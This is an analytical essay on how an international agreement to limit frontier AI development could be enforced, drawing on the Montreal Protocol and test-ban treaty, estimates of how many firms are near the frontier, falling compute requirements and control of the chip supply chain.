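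A tariff can make a large difference to a single country. With a $25 target and all the other high-income countries in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion with a 4 percent tariff. Most of that gain comes from trade, and much of it from tariffs the United States would collect on the countries still outside.

The simulation assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that small tariffs enrich the countries imposing them, but either assumption could fail. China or the United States could answer a tariff with one of its own, and an AI agreement that withheld chips from outsiders would cost the sellers revenue. Penalties are less credible when they also hurt the members imposing them. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility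 and legitimacy.

### Paying states to join, and waiting for enough of them

Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the ten-state example, a coalition of three gives each member 11.5 and each outsider 15.5. A fourth member would raise the coalition's total payoff to 56. The original three could give the newcomer 15.5, matching what it received as an outsider, and still have 13.5 each. But each of the three could then get 15.5 by leaving, so the payment works only if they can commit to staying.

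Nordhaus adds that negotiations over money can be unstable. If three regions share a surplus of 300 equally and a majority can change the terms, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue this way without end. Nordhaus excluded payments between countries from the simulation for this reason, although he would exempt the poorest countries from the club's obligations.

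Under a minimum participation clause, states have no obligations until a stated number or share of them has joined. If the clause requires all ten states in the example, no state can free ride, because a single refusal keeps the agreement from starting. A state gets 50 if it joins and 9.5 if it refuses.

But the threat to abandon everything has to be believable. If one state refuses, the other nine would get 41.5 each by going ahead without it and only 9.5 by abandoning the agreement, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. If they did, the holdout would get 81.5. A state that expects the others to rewrite the clause therefore has a strong reason to refuse. If they keep the clause instead, a single refusal deprives all ten of the agreement.

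### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined all of these devices. The original text and the early ratifications appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Members agreed to freeze their consumption of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998.

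The treaty would take effect on January 1, 1989 if at least eleven parties representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it by then, and otherwise 90 days after they did. The consumption requirement was the important condition, because it meant that a group of countries that consumed little could not bring the treaty into force by themselves, and no state with less than a third of world consumption could block it alone. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified it, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union.

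The trade measures came in stages. Within a year of the start, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, possibly including refrigerators, and ban those imports too. They also had to consider banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Members had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members and could not give new subsidies for exporting equipment to make the chemicals. The current text, the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, also bans exports of the chemicals to non-members.

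An outsider could escape the trade bans by proving to the members that it followed the same rules and by submitting its data. This tied the penalty to a state's conduct rather than its signature, and made it harder to criticize as a way of coercing countries into joining. Under a later addition, a state that belongs to the treaty but has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

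Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the controls by ten years, provided they stayed below that level. Few of these potential new entrants mattered much in 1987, but their consumption could have grown enough to cancel out the cuts elsewhere. Other states gained nothing by waiting, because a state that joined late immediately took on all the obligations that applied to the founders. The treaty also allowed no reservations, so a state could not sign and opt out of the parts it disliked.

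By November 1989, membership had reached 50. China and India had still not joined and wanted financial help. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialized countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the treaty now has 198 parties.

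It is hard to establish how much of this growth is due to the trade bans, because almost everyone joined before the bans had been applied to many countries. The threat was strongest for states that hoped to export to the members, and it grew as more countries joined, much as in Nordhaus's simulation. It was probably weaker for China and India, which had large home markets, and the timing suggests that money mattered more to them. The industry was also finding substitutes, which made the cuts cheaper than they had looked in 1987. Frontier AI systems have no comparable substitute, and a state that gave one up would lose far more than a state that gave up a refrigerant.

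### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows both the benefit and the risk of a demanding participation clause. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. This means no nuclear-armed state would have to accept the ban while a rival remained free to test. But any of the 44 could block the treaty, including India, which had already announced that it would not sign.

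Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) from CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that is preparing to verify the ban. This did not bring entry into force closer, because Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify first. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ratifications by 35 of those states, most recently Indonesia in 2012. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

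One country's refusal can give others an excuse. The US Senate voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. Moscow gave the American failure to ratify as its reason, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand a short-notice inspection on the ground. CTBTO's network already operates provisionally. It monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, and 293 of its planned 321 stations were certified by the end of 2025. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the United States accused China in 2026 of having carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020, and that the available seismic data could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An inspection might have settled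 whether the test took place.

Even so, the treaty has had some value. The only states known to have tested since it opened for signature are India and Pakistan, both in 1998, and North Korea, most recently in 2017, and none of them had signed. This doesn't prove that signing held the others back, because the states most willing to sign may have been those that had already finished testing. But restraint can evidently last for decades without a binding treaty, at least when states have little need to do what they have given up. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports, however, that both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

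A lower threshold would have brought the test ban into force years ago and allowed inspections among its members. But it would not have bound the nine missing states, which include seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. A participation clause determines whether an agreement waits for the important states or starts without them, but it does not by itself make them want to join. The Montreal Protocol combined its threshold with trade measures and, later, payments. The test ban had no similar penalties or rewards for the states that stayed out.

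A frontier AI agreement could take effect once states with a set share of the world's computing power had joined, which would be closer to the ozone treaty, or once every state on a named list had joined, which would be closer to the test ban. A threshold based on computing power would avoid giving small powers a veto, though it could also let the agreement start without a state that had little computing power at the time but enough to cause a catastrophe.

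### Joining and complying

As Barrett stresses, a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. These aims can conflict. A harsh penalty for members that cheat discourages cheating, but it also discourages states from joining, since a state that stays out never faces the penalty.

Even an honest state may hesitate to join if inspectors can make mistakes. Suppose that cheating would bring a member a gain of 10, that inspectors catch a cheat half the time, and that they wrongly accuse an honest member 5 percent of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of a penalty by 45 percentage points, from 5 to 50 percent, so the penalty must be above about 22 to deter it. If membership is otherwise worth 4 to an honest state, the state will join only if the penalty is below 80, since 5 percent of 80 is 4. A penalty between about 22 and 80 would therefore deter cheating without keeping honest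 states out.

If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to deter cheating, and at that level no honest state would join. A harsher penalty cannot fix this, so inspectors would have to catch more cheats or accuse fewer innocent members, or membership would have to become more valuable. This matters for AI because a training run or a research program may be much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

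The ability to withdraw sets another limit. The test-ban treaty lets a state leave with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). Most treaties allow some form of withdrawal. A member facing severe punishment can leave, so in the long run a treaty can hardly punish its members more than it punishes outsiders.

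The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol contained detailed trade measures against non-members but left the treatment of members that broke the rules for a later meeting. In 1992 the members agreed on possible responses, ranging from help with compliance and warnings to suspension of a member's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights. A member that kept breaking the rules could thus end up in much the same position as a non-member, which was a real threat only because staying outside the treaty was already expensive.

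## How many companies can build frontier AI, and how fast do others catch up?

The models of races and coalitions take the number of competitors as given. In frontier AI, that number depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as a competitor. In early December 2026, two companies were at the frontier, at least five were within six months of it, and probably about ten were within a year.

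### Two, five or ten

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Among Chinese companies, Moonshot scored 46, and DeepSeek and Zhipu each scored 32.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far behind developers are in time rather than index points. It checks when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a related index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind and Amazon's was 177. Google presumably trails by less than Moonshot, since it scored higher in October.

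Anthropic's own figures suggest that OpenAI is about two months behind. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the release, OpenAI's best public model scored 176.4 on Anthropic's capability index in November, between the scores of Anthropic's public models in August (174.6) and September (177.4). The gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

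| Distance from the leader | Developers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| About two months | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| About three months | also Google, Moonshot | at least 4 |
| Six months | also Amazon | at least 5 |
| Twelve months | probably also DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta, Alibaba, xAI | about 10 |

The last row is a judgment rather than a measurement. Meta had the best model on one of the nine tests in October, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average lag of open-weight models, which include DeepSeek's and Zhipu's, at about four months. Alibaba and xAI are included because they have a record of releasing models within a year of the leaders. Some of these five may already belong in the six-month group, and Amazon made that group's cutoff by less than a week.

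The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new version, Moonshot's was 12 points behind. The new version relies much more on private questions, which leave developers less room to train for the test, according to 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Even so, DeepSeek beat Google's best model on one private coding test, 28 percent to 25.7 percent, and Moonshot had the highest score on another test of work with computers. But on a set of difficult academic questions, Moonshot scored only 37 percent against Anthropic's 68. A company could therefore be at the frontier in one dangerous skill and far behind in another.

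Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that could speed up AI research are getting harder to measure. These are the skills most relevant to an agreement, and they may be the hardest to compare.

Public models are also an incomplete measure of the lag, because developers use their best systems internally before releasing them. By September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its index, above the 179.4 of Claude Fable 5.2, which led the public ranking in December. A rival that matched Fable 5.2 in December would have no lag by Raschka's measure, but would be more than two months behind Anthropic. The rival might also have a better model that it hasn't released.

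Each cut-off roughly corresponds to how long an agreement might last. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped improving their models now, and the others kept improving theirs at the rate the leaders have so far, Google and Moonshot would catch up by about March 2027 and Amazon by about June. An agreement meant to last only a few months could leave out Amazon, but one meant to last two years would need to include almost every company in the table.

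### Companies that did not exist in 2022

xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all founded in 2023, so a negotiator listing the frontier developers at the end of 2022 could not have included them. The three companies reached or approached the frontier in quite different ways.

In February 2025, just under two years after Elon Musk founded xAI, the company's Grok 3 model matched the leading models on many tests. To do this, xAI raised about $12 billion by the end of 2024 and installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, which it says took 122 days.

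DeepSeek, founded and financed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, used far fewer chips. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 modified to comply with American export rules. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and would have cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes staff, earlier research and failed experiments, so it greatly understates the cost of becoming a competitor. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count.

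Moonshot took longer. It raised more than $1 billion in early 2024, with Alibaba as its largest backer, and released Kimi K2 in July 2025. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. By this estimate, training Kimi K2 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek's V3. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) dates Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, to July 2026, more than three years after Moonshot's founding. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier.

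Inflection AI shows that money and chips are not enough to build frontier AI. The American start-up, founded in 2022, had raised about $1.5 billion by mid-2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, more than ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. In March 2024 it announced a model that came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then almost a year old. Later that month Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models.

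Developers can also fall behind. In July 2024, Meta's largest Llama model was 71 days behind the frontier, closer than Kimi K3 was two years later, but Meta now trails the leaders overall. An agreement based on a fixed list of companies would soon cover some that had fallen behind and omit others that had caught up.

### The moving frontier and the fixed line

Two trends have opposite effects on the number of capable developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes them with a simple model in which a developer's spending on compute determines how well its AI performs. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation.

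These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget produces a better system. A company that spends a hundred times as much as its rivals therefore still reaches new capabilities first, even as they catch up to its earlier results.

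Leaders have also raised their budgets, which reduces the number of companies that can keep up with the frontier. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders' advantage to grow for some time as budgets rose and leaders kept their new algorithms to themselves.

An agreement that stopped the leaders from advancing would remove that advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that when an AI system is already about as good as it can usefully be, as with software that reads handwritten digits, the leaders gain little from further improvements and smaller developers catch up. A legal limit on capability would have the same effect on leaders who obeyed it. They would have to stay at the limit while the access effect allowed more and more outsiders to reach it.

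The cost of a single leading run may have grown more slowly in the last two years than many outsiders assumed. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used less than 10^26 FLOP, but that future models would be much bigger. Yet according to 机器之心, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 also took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports an outside guess of around 10^27 FLOP for one of Anthropic's largest models. That guess could still be right, since Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models covers most of them, not all.

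However, a frontier developer pays for much more than its final training run. It also needs compute to try out ideas, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a score. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. How much of the rest an outsider could obtain depends on who controls the chip supply.

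### A thousand chips

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. Suppose an agreement freezes the frontier at a level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, and an outsider has 1,000 chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. That speed is realistic for a modern chip, since DeepSeek's chips averaged about 3.3×10^14 when it trained V3.

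Together the chips perform 4×10^17 FLOP per second, so the run would take 2.5×10^8 seconds, or about eight years, which is longer than any outsider would attempt. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the compute required falls by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, to about 4.6×10^23 FLOP. The same chips could then finish the run in 13 days, and it would be only a seventh of the size of the one DeepSeek completed in 2024.

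The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

| Years since the freeze | Time needed with sixfold gains a year | With threefold gains | With twofold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 2.6 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 80 days | 11 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 13 days | 107 days | 1 year |

Even with twofold annual gains, a run that was infeasible at the start becomes possible after three years. At the time of the freeze, an outsider would need about 29,000 chips to finish within 100 days, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. After three years of sixfold annual gains, it would need 134 chips and about $640,000, which thousands of companies and universities could afford.

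Better hardware would make it easier still. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of 2.8 over three years. But the example covers only the final training run. An outsider would also have to discover the improved algorithms or get them from someone else.

### Would the gains continue?

The leading companies produce much of this progress, so restraint could slow it. They employ many of the best researchers and have the most compute for experiments. They also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, when information leaks, or when someone else has the same idea.

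Anthropic clearly thinks its methods would help its rivals. It gave the evaluation group METR unusual access to study how far AI was speeding up its research, but kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

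An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would let the leaders keep discovering such methods, and some would reach outsiders. If it also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, outsiders would get far fewer methods from the leaders. They could still do their own research, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have developed and published important methods. If restraint cut progress from sixfold a year to 2.4-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, then after three years the outsider with 1,000 chips would need about six and a half months instead of 13 days, but that would still be well within its reach.

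Gains in large training runs may also fail to carry over to small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. An outsider whose run is 216 times smaller than the original could then benefit much less from the leaders' discoveries than the sixfold figure suggests.

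Davidson thinks this effect is small for a leading company that keeps its compute constant, because such companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their runs grow little in between. In one of Davidson's illustrations, correcting for the growth of the runs lowers the yearly gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. The correction is probably larger for a small outsider, because it needs methods that work at a small fraction of the leader's scale, while the leader only has to do without further growth. The size of that correction has to be measured, and it could determine whether an agreement has two years or six before small developers reach the line.

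Estimates based on test scores, such as that of Ho and colleagues, may also be too high. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions or similar ones, which makes a small new model look closer in ability to a large old one than it is.

On the other hand, an outsider that already has a good pretrained model might not need another large training run, because it could keep improving that model with reinforcement learning. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5, mainly because of reinforcement learning.

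A fixed limit on training compute is therefore a poor way to hold capability at a fixed level. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run and without slowing its research. California and New York use that figure to define frontier models, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 instead. To keep up with sixfold yearly gains, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold about tenfold again every sixteen months.

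backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew a bleak conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure. A proposed agreement called Plan A would make new algorithms public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less compute than the plan assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, if they aren't already. One reply argued that secret projects would therefore be easier and a pause could not last as long. Another was less worried, because Anthropic's most capable models may have needed more than 10^26 FLOP, and what matters is how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities take. But that only postpones the problem for as long as algorithms keep improving. Three years of sixfold gains would bring even a run of 10^27 FLOP down to 4.6×10^24, only slightly more than DeepSeek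 used for V3.

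## How far does control of the chip supply limit who can compete?

If the frontier were frozen at 10^26 FLOP, an outsider would need about 29,000 modern AI chips to finish a training run of that size within 100 days. Almost no state could make those chips itself. The chipmaking machines, processors and memory come from a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, so the governments of those countries could in principle decide who competes. China is the main exception because it already makes enough AI chips for such a run.

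### From the lithography machine to the data center

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to project a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Its older deep-ultraviolet machines compete with machines from Nikon and Canon in Japan. A factory can make finer patterns with an older machine by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has not let it sell EUV machines to China. The United States also claims authority over the machines because they contain American technology.

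The next step is fabrication. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all AI computing power comes from chips made by one company in Taiwan, TSMC. In 2025, TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's revenue from making chips for other companies, and Samsung in South Korea took about 7 percent. Samsung and the American company Intel both have EUV machines but make few of the leading AI chips.

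A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025. TSMC then does most of the packaging, which joins processors and memory into single units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks processors, memory and packaging because shortages of these three components limit production.

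American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI measures their output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and assumes that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Google is the strongest alternative. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter, about a third of Nvidia's quarterly average.

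Most of these chips end up in the data centers of a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies. The US government could therefore restrict either of them through its cloud providers.

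AI compute is distributed just as unevenly among countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent.

### The coordination advantage

An outsider needs every step of this chain to have its own supply of advanced chips, so a coalition can stop it by closing just one. In an earlier example, ten developers each had a 10 percent chance of refusing to comply, and the chance that all ten complied was only 35 percent. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each had a 10 percent chance of refusing to join a supplier coalition, the chance that at least one of them joined would be 99.9 percent.

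A single supplier can stop a newcomer from building a chip industry, but it can't stop an existing industry from selling chips. If only the Netherlands joined, ASML could refuse to deliver new machines, but TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has. An outsider needs only one willing seller at each step, so ASML alone can cut off the supply of EUV machines, but cutting off memory takes all three producers.

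The United States can intervene at more steps in the chip supply chain than any other country. It has authority over Nvidia, Google, Intel and Micron, and it claims the right to regulate chips that foreign factories make with American technology. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, argues that if the United States, China and their close allies formed a coalition, other countries would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

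It may therefore matter more that chip suppliers join an agreement than that every potential user does. If the suppliers refused to sell to it, a rich state that makes no chips could stay outside the agreement and still be unable to compete, at least until better algorithms reduced the number of chips required. This is a major advantage over climate agreements, whose members can't stop outsiders from polluting by refusing to sell them the means.

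### A supplier that refuses to join

The same concentration gives great leverage to any supplier state that stays out. South Korean companies, for example, make high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it currently limits Huawei, China's leading chip company. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei got ten times as much of this memory as it can expect from Chinese factories in 2028, its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch considers smuggling on this scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. But if South Korea stayed out of an agreement, its companies could sell the memory openly.

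Epoch's figures imply that this would take about 40 percent of the world's supply, so South Korea would have to turn away Nvidia and other customers. The members could also retaliate by withholding ASML's machines. Both sides would lose a lot, which puts South Korea in a strong position to negotiate the terms of joining.

A state can also retaliate by withholding a product from outside the chip supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States during their trade dispute. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart those shipments.

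If the United States refused to join, the other countries would have little to withhold from it. It already has most of the world's AI chips, and its companies design most of the new ones. Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop its supply from growing, but it would keep the chips it has.

### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed what it allows. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, BIS decides case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and they can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they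 ship to American customers. BIS still refuses applications for more powerful chips by default.

Few licensed chips may now be reaching China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

On November 19 BIS extended the controls to rented chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a license for chips they know will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million points on BIS's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses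 for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Most American companies operating there are exempt.

The United States has been more generous to the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) has let the Emirati government, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones get advanced chips without a license since July 10. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply for approval again. Other buyers in the Emirates still need a license, as do buyers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the other Gulf states. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to chips as a reward to states that accept its terms.

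### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of their processors. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because each is much weaker than Nvidia's chips, they would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

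Without EUV machines, SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. A Chinese laboratory reportedly had a prototype EUV machine by 2025, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have production machines until after 2030.

Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to use it up this year. Chinese factories can supply enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory instead.

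Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

These comparisons with Nvidia matter for commercial competition, but the absolute number of chips would matter more under an agreement that froze the frontier. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents is about 30 times what the 10^26 FLOP run requires. Even if the software wasted most of that capacity, one year's production would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that in an optimistic scenario Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, half to three-quarters of what Nvidia makes now.

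Chip controls alone therefore can't keep China from the frontier. China could also equip an outsider for the same run with about 3 percent of Huawei's 2026 production, although Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make and would resent losing them. Because China could supply outsiders, it is one of the suppliers a coalition needs.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. This would be about a third of the country's AI compute and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

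Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips in known cases, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It then multiplied the estimated number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is how much of the smuggling the authorities and journalists have found, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths.

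In the largest known case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI puts these at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though some may not have reached China. Trade statistics also point to large flows through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

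AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a more recent and higher estimate, from the research company SemiAnalysis, that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other overhead, so these chips would be equivalent to about a million H100s, or to more than that if many were newer models.

Smuggling is easier because the Chinese government tolerates it. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise openly. If China joined an agreement, its police could go after the dealers, and smugglers would have to sell to countries outside it, which have smaller markets and fewer data centers. But such a country would need far fewer chips than China has received, and scarcity would make each chip more profitable to smuggle.

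Renting computing power through the cloud avoids the need to move chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the November rule, points out that there were no limits on how much a Chinese customer could rent, and that nobody outside the cloud companies seemed to know the total. The new rule has already had an effect. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the rule came into force.

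The table compares these sources with the 29,000 chips needed for the 10^26 FLOP run.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Runs it could support at once |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | 30 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 23 |
| The Supermicro case alone, if all the chips arrived | 141,000 | 5 |
| Renting up to the new American threshold at one data center | 760 | less than one |

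These numbers cover only final training runs, so they overstate how many full competitors each source could support. Rented chips are easier to take back than smuggled ones, because the owner can cut off a customer within minutes, while a government has to find smuggled chips before it can seize them.

### Chips that are already out there

A coalition that stopped selling chips to an outsider would still have to deal with the chips the outsider already had. MIRI expects this stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but the available evidence suggests it would shrink slowly. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year, and half would still have been working after seven years. The real loss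 was probably smaller, since a restart or repair fixes many faults.

Older chips currently lose importance much faster than they wear out, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips more than a year old account for only about 40 percent of all the computing power ever sold. This depends on production continuing to grow, so if an agreement stopped the leaders from adding chips, an outsider's old chips would keep their relative value.

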